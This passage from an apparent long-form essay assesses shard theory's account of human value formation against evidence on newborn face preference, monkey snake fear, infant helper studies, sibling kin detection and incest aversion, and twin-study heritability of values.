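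Morton and Johnson admit they cannot entirely rule out learning, since even a baby half an hour old has had some time to learn. But they point out that learning should make the preference stronger with age. They found no such trend in one group of newborns, and among 20 babies on their second day of life, the older ones had a weaker preference. Johnson, Senju and Tomalski (2015) modified the theory in *The two-process theory of face processing*, in light of two more decades of evidence from babies, adults and other primates.

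None of this shows that newborns care about people. Morton and Johnson say in a footnote that by "preference" they do not mean "willful preference or motivated interest". They also found that newborns turned far more towards a checkerboard designed to suit their eyesight than towards a face, which suggests that newborns can turn towards something without valuing it. The tests also do not establish that seeing a face is rewarding, because the babies, unlike the chicks with their pedals, did not have to do anything to make one appear.

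A bias in attention could still have a large effect on what a person later values. A baby who keeps turning towards faces will often be looking at one when milk or warmth arrives, so under the learning rule in the juice example, thoughts about people will get more credit than thoughts about curtains. The newborn experiments thus support one part of Pope and Turner's explanation of why people save drowning children, the inborn tendency to look at large eyes, but they do not test the other part, the smile detector.

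Morton and Johnson considered whether the face template, CONSPEC, does more than turn the baby's head. It might also send CONLERN a signal to learn whenever a face is in view, much as the masks in gradient routing control which parts of a network each example changes. They could not tell whether babies have such a signal, and thought the simplest possibility was that CONLERN is an ordinary learning mechanism that learns about faces because babies look at them so much. They could rule out a stricter arrangement in chicks, where the template blocks everything that does not match it, because chicks can still learn to prefer artificial objects after the template has begun to work.

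### Frightened monkeys

People are much more likely to have phobias of snakes, spiders and heights than of hammers, guns or electrical outlets, even though the modern objects may be at least as likely to hurt them. In 1971, the psychologist Martin Seligman suggested that humans are born prepared to learn some fears quickly because those dangers threatened their ancestors. On this account, people inherit a readiness to learn the fear rather than the fear itself.

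This is hard to test in people, who have nearly all heard that snakes are dangerous. *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys* (Cook and Mineka, 1989) avoided the problem by using monkeys raised in a laboratory. Monkeys from the wild are usually terrified of snakes, but most laboratory monkeys are not. Laboratory monkeys soon become afraid if they watch another monkey panic at a snake, and Mineka and Cook found in separate experiments that one session was enough.

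Cook and Mineka tested whether monkeys would learn to fear anything that frightened another monkey. They filmed two monkeys reacting with fear to a live snake and a very large toy snake, then edited the film so that the same behavior appeared to be a reaction to either a smaller toy snake or artificial flowers. Twenty-two laboratory monkeys each watched one version over 12 sessions. Before and after these sessions, each monkey had to reach over a toy snake or artificial flowers to get a piece of food.

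At first, both groups reached over these objects as readily as over blocks of wood. After the films, the monkeys that had seen the snake version took much longer to reach over a toy snake, and more often grimaced, backed away or clutched the cage. The monkeys that had seen the flower version took food from behind the flowers as before. In a second experiment, another 20 monkeys learned to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit.

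Monkeys had difficulty learning about the flowers only when the flowers were paired with fear. In earlier work, Cook and Mineka had used the same filmed flowers and snakes as signals for food, and monkeys learned about both at fairly similar speeds.

The simple learning rule in the juice example cannot produce this result. If watching a terrified monkey counts as a reward of −1, and the watcher's brain represents the snake and the flowers equally strongly, the rule predicts equal fear of both. To match the experiment, the learning rate would have to be close to zero when flowers are paired with fright but normal when they are paired with food. Greater attention to snakes would not explain the difference either, because the monkeys would then also have learned faster that snakes signal food.

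In *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, Ohman and Mineka (2001) propose that mammals have an evolved fear module centred on the amygdala, a part of the brain. In their account, things that threatened our ancestors activate the module automatically, and most readily when the situation is already unpleasant. That last feature could explain why snakes had no advantage when food was at stake.

Byrnes's framework allows for such a module, since it includes both inborn detectors and specialised learning rules. Animals can also see snakes, so evolution did not face the problem that Turner raised about death. And the fear fits the shard theorists' broad definition of a value, because the monkey learns it and it makes the monkey leave food alone. But the experiment does not fit well with their description of the inborn part as crude. It also supports Miller's complaint that they seldom ask what selection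 would have favoured. The fact that brains learn from reward does not by itself give any reason to expect that the monkeys would come to fear crocodiles and not rabbits, but someone who asked which animals had been dangerous to their ancestors could have guessed it.

The evidence from children is weaker. Bownds (2008), in *innate fear of snakes in young humans*, describes an experiment in which children aged three to five paid more attention to pictures of snakes than to pictures of caterpillars, flowers or frogs, whether or not they had seen snakes before. Despite the title, the experiment measured attention, and a child can notice a snake quickly without fearing it. Dubi and colleagues (2008) tested whether toddlers learn from other people's reactions to fear some things more than others. They found no significant difference when they compared snakes and spiders with flowers and mushrooms.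 Prepared fear is well supported in monkeys, but its extent in humans is less certain.

### Helpers and hinderers

Concern for other people is very different from a fear of snakes, and the best-known evidence that babies have something like it came from a 2007 study by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom. They showed infants a character that tried to climb a hill and failed. A helper then pushed it up, or a hinderer pushed it down. Given a choice between the two, most infants chose the helper. Later studies reported that infants also prefer characters who share fairly or protect a victim, and some researchers began to speak of an "innate moral core".

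Attempts to repeat the hill study had mixed results, so a large group of researchers, including Hamlin, tested it jointly, using a method they had registered in advance. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, by Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, reported the results in January 2025. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months, and the analysis included 567 of them. Of those who saw the climber, 49.34% chose the helper. In a version where the characters pushed a lifeless object, 55.85% chose the one that had pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from chance.

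If about half of the 567 infants saw the climber, the margin of error is roughly six percentage points either way, which is consistent with a slight preference but not a strong one. The researchers excluded 44% of the infants they tested, but this could hide a strong preference only if most of those infants would have chosen the helper. Lucca and colleagues conclude that the preference is weaker than earlier studies suggested, develops later, or does not exist. Their result applies to the hill scene, and the studies of sharing and of protecting victims need separate tests.

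### Five days old

Six months later, Hamlin also co-authored a study whose results seemed to suggest the opposite. Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025), in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, showed pairs of short films of plain grey balls to babies in a hospital in Catania, most of them about five days old. In one pair, a ball approached another ball in one film and backed away from it in the other. In the second pair, a ball pushed a struggling climber up a slope in one film and down it in the other. As a control, other babies saw films in which the second ball never moved by itself, so there was nobody to approach or help. Each group contained 18 babies.

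| Films | Average time looking at approach or helping | Average time looking at avoidance or hindering | Babies who looked longer at approach or helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach and avoidance | 44.5 s | 25.1 s | 14 of 18 |
| The same, with a lifeless ball | 30.6 s | 30.8 s | 8 of 18 |
| Helping and hindering | 45.6 s | 30.1 s | 14 of 18 |
| The same, with a lifeless ball | 31.6 s | 37.5 s | 6 of 18 |
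| Helping and hindering, repeated with new babies | 45.2 s | 28.2 s | 14 of 18 |

The researchers preregistered their repeat of the helping experiment, which makes the basic difference in looking times more credible. They had hoped to repeat the control too, but Geraci moved to another university and lost access to newborns. Only the control shows that the babies were responding to an interaction between two characters and didn't just prefer to watch things go up.

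The groups are also small. If 14 of 18 babies look longer at helping, the true proportion could be from just over half to more than nine in ten. In the first helping experiment, the difference came entirely from the first minute-long showing, when babies watched the helper for 27.5 seconds and the hinderer for 12.8. In the second showing, the viewing times were almost equal. Babies in the control group began with the opposite preference, for the film in which the lifeless ball went down. The repeat experiment did not show the same change between showings, so it is unclear how to interpret either pattern.

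Geraci and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that the babies had learned to tell helping from hindering, because they could hardly have seen either. This seems right, though five days is enough for some visual learning. In a study that Morton and Johnson cite, babies whose average age was less than two days looked longer at their mother's face than at another woman's, perhaps because they recognised her hairline.

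It is much less clear what the babies responded to. When a helper pushes the climber up, both balls move the way the climber was already trying to go, while a hinderer moves against it. Geraci and colleagues accept that the babies may have preferred to watch the characters' movements match, without judging whether the push was kind. They also suggest that the visual system itself may detect such patterns, in which case the babies would not need to work out what the climber wanted.

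The two studies of helping do not directly contradict each other, because one measured where newborns look and the other measured which character much older infants choose. Both results could be correct if the preference for helpers develops as face preference does. Newborns' habit of following faces fades within weeks, and a different mechanism then controls where they look. An early tendency to watch helpful movements could fade in the same way, leaving no preference for helpers at six months. Nobody has shown that this happens, and the newborn result may not replicate in a larger study.

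Even if the 2007 result had held up, it would not have refuted Pope and Turner's inference that babies have no recognisable values before they have a rough world model, since a six-month-old has had time to build one. The newborn result is more relevant, but those babies only looked, and shard theory already allows for biases of attention such as a tendency to look at helping. Chicks again provide a somewhat better case. Geraci and colleagues cite evidence that female chicks with no visual experience may keep further away from an aggressor than from its victim. Those chicks acted on what they saw, and no past reward explains their behaviour, although an inborn reflex could. An experimenter could try a version of the chick's pedal with newborn babies, such as a dummy that keeps a film running only while the baby sucks hard. If babies worked harder to see the helper than the hinderer, the sight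 of helping would probably be rewarding to them. Shard theorists would then have to add an inborn reward to their list that is much closer to a moral concern than the taste of sugar is.

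## Brothers and sisters: care and sexual aversion

Shard theory seems to explain care between brothers and sisters more easily than their sexual aversion. In CHAI's example, a friend's smile triggers reward, and a sister's smile would do the same. Years of games, jokes and shared meals would strengthen thoughts about her until her brother wanted her to be happy. But people who grow up together also tend to find the idea of sex with each other unappealing or disgusting, and pleasant time together does not predict that. Adults often fall in love with their friends. If a shard already draws a man towards a particular woman, one might expect her to attract him more than a stranger would.

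In 1891, the Finnish philosopher and anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed that people have an innate aversion to sex with anyone they lived closely with from early childhood. He thought it evolved because inbreeding harms the offspring. Freud believed that people's first sexual wishes are for members of their own family, and that only the incest taboo keeps people from acting on them. Studying siblings cannot settle the question, because they grow up both together and with the taboo. Researchers therefore looked for unrelated children raised together.

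### Taiwanese brides and kibbutz classmates

In northern Taiwan, some families used to adopt a young girl and raise her as both a daughter and their son's future wife. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf compared these "minor" marriages with "major" ones, in which the couple first met on their wedding day. *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion* (Shor and Simchai, 2009) summarises his findings from more than 14,000 marriages. Major marriages produced 25% more children, and minor marriages were 2.5 times as likely to end in divorce. Minor marriages did worst when the girl had joined the family before age three.

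These families wanted the couple to have children, so a simple ban on sex cannot explain the difference. But adopted girls were often treated harshly, and minor marriages had low status. The girls who arrived youngest also had the most years to grow resentful of the family, so the effect of age does not rule out resentment as an explanation. Another critic, Read, points out that the couple grew up as brother and sister and learned otherwise only around the time of the marriage. Minor marriages still produced more than four children on average, which suggests weaker attraction at most.

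The other famous case is the Israeli kibbutzim, collective farming communities where children lived from birth in a shared house with others their age and saw their parents for a few hours a day. Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages of people who had grown up this way. He had expected about 4% of the couples to come from the same peer group, but only 14 (0.5%) did. None of the 14 had spent all of their first six years together, and Shepher concluded that an aversion forms by age six. Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, notes that 12 of the couples had shared a group only after age three, so the same data would also support a cut-off at three.

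Marriage records are a poor measure of desire, especially because most of these people met many other potential partners during military service. In *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim*, Shor (2015) cites a reanalysis by Hartung, who found that the number of marriages was close to the number expected given the other partners available.

Shor and Simchai asked 60 adults who had spent at least their first six years in the communal system whether they had been attracted to their peers. Of these, 33.3% recalled strong attraction to at least one peer and 20% moderate attraction. Another 43.3% had been indifferent, and only two people described an aversion. Half mentioned not wanting to damage the group as a reason for the lack of attraction or for not acting on it. Shor and Simchai think closeness within a group discourages couples from forming, because everyone must go on living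 together if a romance fails.

Their method made attraction easy to find. They recruited people partly through personal acquaintance, and counted anyone who had been attracted to at least one of about six opposite-sex peers. They did not ask how attractive outsiders had seemed compared with those peers. Even so, the interviews are hard to reconcile with a strong and general aversion.

In 2012, Lieberman and Lobel surveyed 49 people raised in kibbutzim. Men who had lived longer with a female peer found the idea of sex with her less appealing, as Westermarck would predict, but women showed the opposite pattern. The men's average ratings in the two samples were only −2.05 and −1.39 on a scale from −10 to 10. Participants also judged sex between siblings far more harshly than sex between classmates, although kibbutz children spent more time with classmates than with siblings. Shor attributes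 this difference to the taboo. Time together cannot be the whole explanation, but an inborn mechanism might also respond to other evidence of kinship.

### Detecting kin

Evolutionary psychologists have proposed a mechanism of this kind. Cosmides and Tooby (2013) describe the mind as "packed with content-rich adaptive problem-solving systems". They compare these to expert systems, computer programs that apply specialised rules to one kind of problem. Each system in the mind has its own concepts, inference methods and decision rules, and particular cues activate it. On this view, general learning from reward could not by itself produce the right behaviour towards relatives.

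Relatives pose two problems. Helping a sister can spread a person's own genes, because she shares many of them, while having children with her risks giving them two copies of a harmful gene variant. Both problems require an estimate of who is related to whom. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, propose that the brain makes this estimate as follows:

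1. Inborn circuits register two cues. One is seeing one's own mother care for a newborn baby. The other is the number of years spent living with another child while both receive parental care.
2. A "kinship estimator" combines the cues. The first cue is more reliable, so the estimator relies on it when it is available. A younger child cannot have seen an older sibling as a newborn, and has to rely on the years.
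3. The brain stores the result, called a kinship index, separately for each familiar person.
4. A high index increases the motive to help that person and makes the thought of sex with them more aversive.

Lieberman and colleagues argue that the choice of cues must be inborn, because a child could learn which cues indicate kinship only if it already knew who its relatives were.

This design offers a way around the problem Turner raised, that genes cannot specify in advance which neurons will encode a learned concept. Suppose a four-year-old girl watches her mother feed her newborn brother. Looking at him activates some neurons in her cortex. If an inborn circuit detects the scene and sends a signal that links whichever neurons are active to the kinship index, those neurons can activate the index when she later sees or thinks about him. Genes would have to specify the detector, the signal and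 the connections from the index to the two motives, while learning would link this particular boy to the index. This is only an illustration, because Lieberman and colleagues describe a computation and do not identify the neurons that perform it.

To use the first cue, the girl must recognise her own mother, whom she also had to learn to identify. Lieberman and colleagues suggest that close contact after birth allows mother and baby to identify each other, which gives the child a starting point for identifying siblings. A link of the same kind, perhaps resembling a chick's imprinting, would therefore have to form first. The second cue requires a running total for every familiar child.

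The mechanism doesn't represent the concept of a sibling. *Evolutionary explanations and the debunking of moral beliefs* describes how the philosopher Bernard Williams used this as an objection to Westermarck's explanation of the incest taboo. Williams objected that the taboo is about siblings, while the supposed instinct is about people one grew up with. This is a problem for deriving the taboo from the instinct, but it is easier for genes to build an instinct that doesn't require the concept of a sibling.

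### Testing the two cues

Lieberman and colleagues tested the model by questioning more than 600 people, most of them young adults. Some reported how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month and whether they would donate a kidney to that sibling. Others rated or ranked their disgust at sexual contact with a sibling, or ranked 19 wrongs that included incest between siblings they did not know. The table gives the correlation between each answer and the number of years the person had lived with the sibling. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

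| Measure | Maternal cue absent (number of sibling pairs) | Maternal cue present (number of sibling pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Help for the sibling | 0.41 (185) | 0.05 (102) |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 (47) | −0.01 (27) |
| Disgust, ranked | 0.33 (114) | −0.10 (129) |
| Disgust, rated (men only) | 0.24 (156) | −0.18 (90) |

Years together predicted both help and aversion in people without the maternal cue, though they accounted for only 6–17% of the variation. In people with the cue, the years made little difference, and people helped more on average. It took roughly 14 to 18 years of living together without the cue to reach the level seen with it. The effects of the two cues are not additive, as they should be if each cue acted separately on each motive, so Lieberman and colleagues infer that the brain first combines the cues into a single estimate.

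The pattern also counts against the simplest shard account of caring about a sibling. A girl who is 14 when her brother is born may live with him for only four years before she leaves home, so shared pleasures have much less time to build a shard. According to the survey, she should still be about as willing to help him as if they had lived together far longer.

However, Lieberman and colleagues measured the maternal cue only indirectly. They counted participants as having the cue if they had lived with the sibling since its birth and were certain they had the same biological mother, without asking whether they remembered their mother feeding the baby. In the data on helping, only 26 of 128 older siblings' relationships lacked the cue, and the younger child in these was nearly always a stepsibling or a half-sibling through the father. People might help these siblings less for many reasons.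 The cue still predicted help after the researchers allowed for years together and beliefs about kinship, but a survey cannot rule out every other difference between such families.

### Norms, familiarity and later studies

Children might instead learn the taboo from other people, in which case aversion should depend on whom they believe to be a sibling. Lieberman and colleagues tested this with participants who had older stepsiblings or adoptive siblings and knew that they were not blood relatives. Participants who had lived with these siblings longer still helped them more (correlation 0.38, 22 pairs), and the men felt more disgust (correlation 0.47, 16 pairs), but these samples are small. Among younger siblings in general, beliefs about kinship predicted help better than years together did, so those beliefs seem to matter too.

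Moral opposition to incest rose with years spent living with a sibling of the opposite sex, but not of the same sex. Years together also did not predict how generous participants considered themselves in general. These findings count against an alternative explanation, that a stable or conservative home produces both long childhoods together and strong views about incest.

Another possibility is habituation, meaning that people respond less to anything they see constantly. This would explain the indifference many kibbutz interviewees described and the lower fertility of minor marriages. It does not explain why someone would feel disgust, or why the number of years spent living together would not matter for people who had known a sibling since birth.

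Later studies have supported the claim about helping better than the one about aversion. Six studies in California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina again found that both cues predicted help for siblings, and that seeing one's father care for the baby had no effect. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* found that living together influenced sibling relations more than genetic relatedness did, which fits shard theory equally well.

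Luo studied sexual aversion by asking 322 Chinese students, whose only sibling was of the opposite sex, to react to a story about incest between a brother and sister. Among the 75 men without the maternal cue, those less than three years apart in age from their sister averaged 9.85 on aversion, compared with 7.15 for the others. The difference remained after Luo controlled for total years living together, which suggests that early childhood matters most. Lieberman and colleagues had found that total years generally predicted aversion better than the age at which siblings began living together. Luo found no effect of the age gap in women, as he had predicted.

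*Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* reports nearly the opposite of the 2007 result. Years with a sibling of the same sex predicted disgust and moral judgement, but years with one of the opposite sex did not. The sample was too small to show why. A larger study, *Opposition to Inbreeding Between Close Kin Reflects Inclusive Fitness Costs*, found that people's objections to different incestuous pairings closely followed the genetic harm involved, but it could not show whether cultural norms were responsible.

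### What shard theory would have to add

A shard theorist could explain the aversion through the taboo, without adding any inborn mechanism. On this account, children notice how adults react to the subject, and those reactions act as penalties that build a shard against incest. This would explain why sex between siblings is judged more harshly than sex between classmates in the kibbutzim. But it doesn't explain why years together should predict disgust towards a stepsibling, if that result holds up in larger samples. Habituation would require only a small addition, a sexual reward circuit that responds less to familiar people, but it wouldn't explain the effect of the maternal cue.

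To account for the whole pattern, shard theory would need something like the kinship index. The index could change what a person finds rewarding, so that a sister's happiness brings more reward and the thought of sex with her brings a penalty. Shards would then develop from these rewards in the usual way. Pope and Turner's framework is compatible with this, but the reward circuitry would no longer be crude, since it would keep a separate record for each familiar person. The idea for the index also came from asking what selection would have favoured, as Miller recommends.

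These surveys did not measure how much siblings enjoyed each other's company, and the two accounts of caring about siblings differ on how much this matters. If shared rewards build the motive to help, people who spent ten happy years with an older brother should help him much more than people who spent ten years quarrelling with theirs. If the motive comes mostly from the kinship index, the difference should be small, and both groups should feel about the same aversion to incest.

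## Twins: what heritable values show

Geoffrey Miller's October 2022 critique of shard theory relies mainly on studies of twins. These studies suggest that genes influence people's values a good deal, and that the home people grow up in influences them less than most parents would expect. Miller found this hard to reconcile with a theory in which people inherit a few crude reward circuits and learn everything else.

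According to Miller, nearly every psychological trait researchers can measure reliably is partly heritable, including political, religious and moral outlooks. Heritability also often rises with age. One review he cites puts the heritability of intelligence at about 20% in infancy and 80% in adulthood. Miller thought shard theory implied that heritability should fall with age, because genes would set up the reward system before birth and experience would then take over. He also cited brain scans that show genetic influence throughout the cortex. The scans are a weak objection compared with the evidence about values, because they measured large-scale wiring and the insulation around nerve fibres, whereas shard theory assumes only that the fine connections are random.

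### How twin studies work

Identical twins have nearly the same DNA. Fraternal twins, like other siblings, share on average half of the genetic variants that differ between people. In the classic twin study, each pair of twins grew up together, so researchers attribute the extra similarity between identical twins to their genes.

The standard model divides the differences between people into three parts that add up to 1. A is the part that goes with genes, and C is the part that goes with a shared upbringing. E is everything else, including luck, friends that only one twin has, and errors of measurement. Identical twins share all of A and C, while fraternal twins share half of A and all of C:

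identical-twin correlation = A + C

fraternal-twin correlation = ½A + C

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves half of A, which gives the usual formula for heritability:

A = 2 × (identical-twin correlation − fraternal-twin correlation)

Suppose that identical twins' scores for respect for tradition have a correlation of 0.50, and fraternal twins' scores have a correlation of 0.30.

- Genes account for 2 × (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.40, or 40% of the differences.
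- Shared upbringing accounts for 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10, or 10%.
- Everything else accounts for 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, or 50%.

The 40% figure means that genes account for 40% of the differences in respect for tradition within a particular population, not 40% of any one person's respect for tradition. It can change if the population changes. In his essay *Heritability*, Byrnes imagines aliens killing half of all Americans at random. The heritability of lifespan would fall sharply, because the attack would account for much of the difference between long and short lives.

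"Shared upbringing" is also narrower than it sounds. Miller described it as covering the experiences of children in the same household and culture, but a reader corrected him about culture. Twin studies nearly always compare people within one culture, so they can't detect what that culture teaches everybody. If every family in a country taught its children to honour the same king, the children's loyalty could be entirely learned, and a twin study would still attribute none of it to upbringing.

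### When the formula goes wrong

*Genetics of biologically based psychological differences* lists the assumptions behind such estimates: twins are typical of the population, identical and fraternal twins share their environments to the same extent, genes have much the same effects in different environments, and people do not choose partners who resemble them.

The assumption about partners is false for politics. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.58 between partners' political values. When parents are genetically similar, their fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant variants, while identical twins still share all of them. If the fraternal twins in the example shared 60%, the same two correlations would imply that genes account for 50%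 of the differences and upbringing for none.

Other errors make genes look more important than they are. People might treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins. If this had raised the identical twins' correlation from 0.45 to 0.50, the true figure for genes would be 30%. Researchers have checked for this by studying twins whose parents were mistaken about which kind they were, and the results generally support the assumption that similar treatment doesn't inflate the correlation. The statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev says in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability* that if genes have different effects in different homes, twin models count the result as heritability.

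Genes can also act in combination. Fraternal twins share about half of their variants but only about a quarter of pairs of variants, so when combinations matter, the formula overestimates A and can give a negative estimate of C.

Byrnes points out that some unequal treatment does not invalidate a twin study. For example, a strong-willed child might make her parents stricter, and their strictness might make her anxious later in life. Identical twins would both go through this more often than fraternal twins would. A twin study would correctly count this as a genetic effect, because heritability includes any route from genes to a trait, even one that runs through other people. High heritability is therefore compatible with a great deal of learning.

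### What the studies found

*Fifty Years of Twin Studies* (Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, 2015) combined virtually all the twin studies published between 1958 and 2012. They covered 17,804 traits from 2,748 publications, and more than 14 million pairs of twins, with many pairs counted more than once. On average, genetic differences accounted for 49% of the variation in a trait (its heritability), and shared upbringing accounted for 17%. For 69% of the traits, the correlations were consistent with twins resembling each other only because of their genes. Miller cites this work as evidence that shared upbringing typically has negligible effects.

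Values look like an exception, however. In the trait group that Polderman and colleagues call "Social Values", the correlation was 0.49 for identical twins and 0.41 for fraternal twins. The formula gives 16% for genes and 33% for shared upbringing. The studies' own models gave an average of 27% for upbringing, and the group's heritability was among the lowest of any trait group. The data on fraternal twins came from far fewer studies, and the margin of error for the 16% extends above 40%. Still, Miller's largest source gives little support to the idea that families hardly affect values.

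Studies of adults' political attitudes usually find more genetic influence. *Political Attitude and Fertility* reports heritabilities from 0.30 to 0.64 across measures and cultures. For conservatism, *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* cites a heritability of 0.65 for men and 0.45 for women in a study of 30,000 twins and relatives in Virginia. A Minnesota study of twins who grew up apart found 0.56, a figure that is harder to attribute to a shared home.

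The results for personal relationships are similar. *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* describes the largest study of its kind on adult attachment, meaning how anxious or avoidant people are with those close to them. Heritability was 45% for anxiety and 39% for avoidance. Shared upbringing had no detectable effect, although psychologists often trace attachment to parenting. On morality, *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations* reports that people's sensitivity to injustice reflects two heritable motives, one principled and one opportunistic.

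The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranges basic values such as security, achievement and benevolence in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. *The genetics of neuroticism and human values* (Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues, 2016) compared participants' values with their polygenic scores for neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distress. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. The association between this score and people's values rose and fell in a wave around the circle, as Schwartz's model predicts. Genes that affect how easily people become distressed may therefore also affect their values, without being genes for those values.

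### Estimates from DNA

Researchers can also look for genetic influence directly in DNA. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Missing Heritability*, they first tested single genes that seemed likely to affect intelligence, depression or crime, and mostly failed. They then searched the whole genome for variants that might each explain 0.1% of the differences or less. Estimates from DNA are usually well below those from twins. Byrnes contrasts twin estimates of around 50% with DNA-based estimates that can be 5% or lower.

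Some newer methods compare siblings. Each child receives a random half of each parent's DNA, so genetic differences between siblings are not mixed up with differences between families. In *Missing Heritability Revisited*, the behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer discusses a review by Gusev in which the best heritability estimates from such methods average about 0.3 across a wide range of traits. Turkheimer concludes that twin studies almost certainly overestimated heritability, and suspects that 0.3 will prove too high as well. He also warns against treating the average of such different traits as a fact of nature.

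Byrnes explains the gap differently. He thinks that for height, and probably for intelligence, DNA studies have missed many variants because of their sample sizes and methods. For adult personality and mental health, he thinks the main reason is that genes act in combination, and methods that add up separate effects can't detect this. The dispute matters for how much experience could explain, but both men accept that the genetic influence is real, which is enough for Miller's basic claim that genes affect values.

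Miller expected AI systems to predict people's values from their genomes, to learn what to respect, but polygenic scores are not yet accurate enough for that. Turkheimer notes that parents' IQ accounts for about half of the variation in their children's IQ, while a properly controlled polygenic score accounts for about 5% "on a good day". An AI system with data on someone's parents would therefore seldom need the person's genome.

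### Arms and smartphones

Even an accurate estimate of a trait's heritability is little help in understanding how genes affect it. Genes build people's arms, but Byrnes points out that the number of arms a person has is barely heritable. Nearly everybody has two, and most exceptions presumably result from accidents. The same would apply to a value that evolution had fixed in everyone. If all people inherited an identical mechanism for detecting kin, twin studies would find no genetic differences in it. This is a problem for Miller, because evolutionary psychologists are mainly interested in adaptations that all humans share, and heritability is a poor tool for finding them.

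Conversely, many heritable traits have no specific basis in the genome. *The winding roads to adulthood*, a study of young adult twins, found heritabilities of 51% for media use and 53% for concern about the environment. Miller himself co-wrote a 2012 twin study on talking and texting on smartphones. Smartphones are too recent for people to have evolved genes specifically for using them, so genes must affect these habits through something more general, such as how much a person enjoys company.

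Some routes from genes to traits are even less direct. Byrnes repeats an example from the sociologist Christopher Jencks, who imagined a society that neglects and bullies children with red hair. Those children might do badly on intelligence tests, and genes for red hair would then look like genes for low intelligence. A reader commenting on *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* suggested a more ordinary case. People whose genes make them small and weak have better reasons to fear aggressive people, so they may learn to be more anxious.

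Miller's own descriptions often fit this account. He writes that extraverts place a higher value on social interaction, and that addictions reflect how rewarding a drug is to different brains. He also cites a meta-analysis of animal behaviour that found an average heritability of 0.24, and interprets differences in boldness, aggression and parental care as differences in how rewarding animals find these behaviours. Shard theorists could accept all of this because, as Byrnes argued, learned behaviour is heritable if genes vary the rewards.

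### Why genes might matter more with age

Byrnes applies the same reasoning to authoritarian attitudes. He imagines a girl called Alice whose inherited reward function would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her. She has a sheltered childhood and never hears an argument for them, so she doesn't become authoritarian as a child. As an adult she meets more people and reads more widely, and is much more likely to come across these ideas and find them appealing. Her genes therefore affect her politics more as she gets older. Byrnes admits he doesn't know what sort of reward function would have this effect.

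A calculation with made-up numbers shows how it could work. In this example, each time a person encounters an idea, her liking for it changes by the sum of two amounts. One is an inherited reward strength, which stays the same every time and has a standard deviation (a measure of how much people differ) of 0.1. The other is luck, which is different every time and has a standard deviation of 1. After *n* encounters, the inherited part contributes (0.1 × *n*)² to the variance in people's liking for the idea, while luck contributes only *n*, because good and bad luck partly cancel out.

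| Encounters | Variance from inherited reward strength | Variance from luck | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 400 | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |

People in this example learn everything from experience, including whether they like the idea, yet heritability rises from 9% to 80%. Miller thought shard theory could not explain this pattern.

The example leaves out parents, who could also push a child in the same direction every day. Their influence would add up as quickly as that of the genes, so Byrnes needs another reason why shared upbringing often matters so little in adults. He offers two, the first of which is that people keep learning. A child learns what feels rewarding around her parents, but later she learns what feels rewarding among friends and colleagues, and tries other ways of living. Some things learned early do last, such as regional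 accents and certain childhood phobias. But adults' opinions can change a great deal, as they have on gay marriage in the United States.

The second reason is that parents control little of the reward. If a girl enjoys defiant thoughts, each one rewards her immediately, perhaps 3,000 times a day, while her parents may praise her only a few times a day. They can't see what she is thinking, so they may praise her when she has misbehaved without getting caught. This plausibly explains why children do not simply absorb their parents' values, although Byrnes does not know what kind of inborn circuit could make defiance rewarding.

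The evidence on age is more mixed than either Miller or Byrnes suggests. Polderman and colleagues found that heritability across all traits fell after adolescence. The studies of conservatism fit Byrnes's account better. One found no sign of genetic influence before age 20 and clear signs afterwards, when many people have left home.

Kandler and colleagues tested a case very close to the example of Alice. They used data from 1,440 German families with twins aged about 15, 21 or 27, and included parents and other siblings so that they could account for people choosing partners like themselves. One measure was right-wing authoritarianism, a preference for order, obedience and established customs. They predicted that genetic influence would rise with age, as people increasingly chose surroundings that suited them. Genetic influence did not rise significantly, but the influence of environments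 that twins share with each other and not with their other siblings grew from negligible at 15 to significant in the older groups. Kandler and colleagues suggest that twins of voting age may discuss politics more with each other and with the same friends.

This counts somewhat against Byrnes's explanation, at least for the attitude he chose. However, the questionnaire had only four items on authoritarianism, and the study may have been too small to detect a moderate rise. The three age groups also contained different people, so the study could not separate the effects of age from those of birth year.

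### Miller's rejoinder, and what might settle it

Pope told Miller that he had not studied behaviour genetics much, but that he roughly expected genes to explain about 50% of the variation in a given trait, including values. He did not think shard theory predicted any particular level of heritability, though it probably ruled out extreme genetic determinism. An average of 49% is therefore consistent with the theory but does not support it, since 20% would have been equally consistent.

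Miller replied that shard theory was a blank-slate theory in function more than in mechanism, because it ignored what inborn rewards evolved to do. For example, he argued that once researchers had labelled jealousy "learned", they overlooked how jealousy over sex differs from jealousy over resources or affection, and how these differ between men and women. He also thought "learning" was a misleading word for much of development. Genes can leave out information such as how objects fall, because every child will pick it up from their surroundings.

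Miller's functional complaint is reasonable, and the studies of fear in monkeys and the surveys of siblings give it some support. Heritability does little to strengthen it, because twin studies measure differences between people and his complaint is mostly about designs that people share. He was only moderately confident that some of shard theory's assumptions conflict with behaviour genetics, and he left open whether a revised version of the theory could avoid the conflict.

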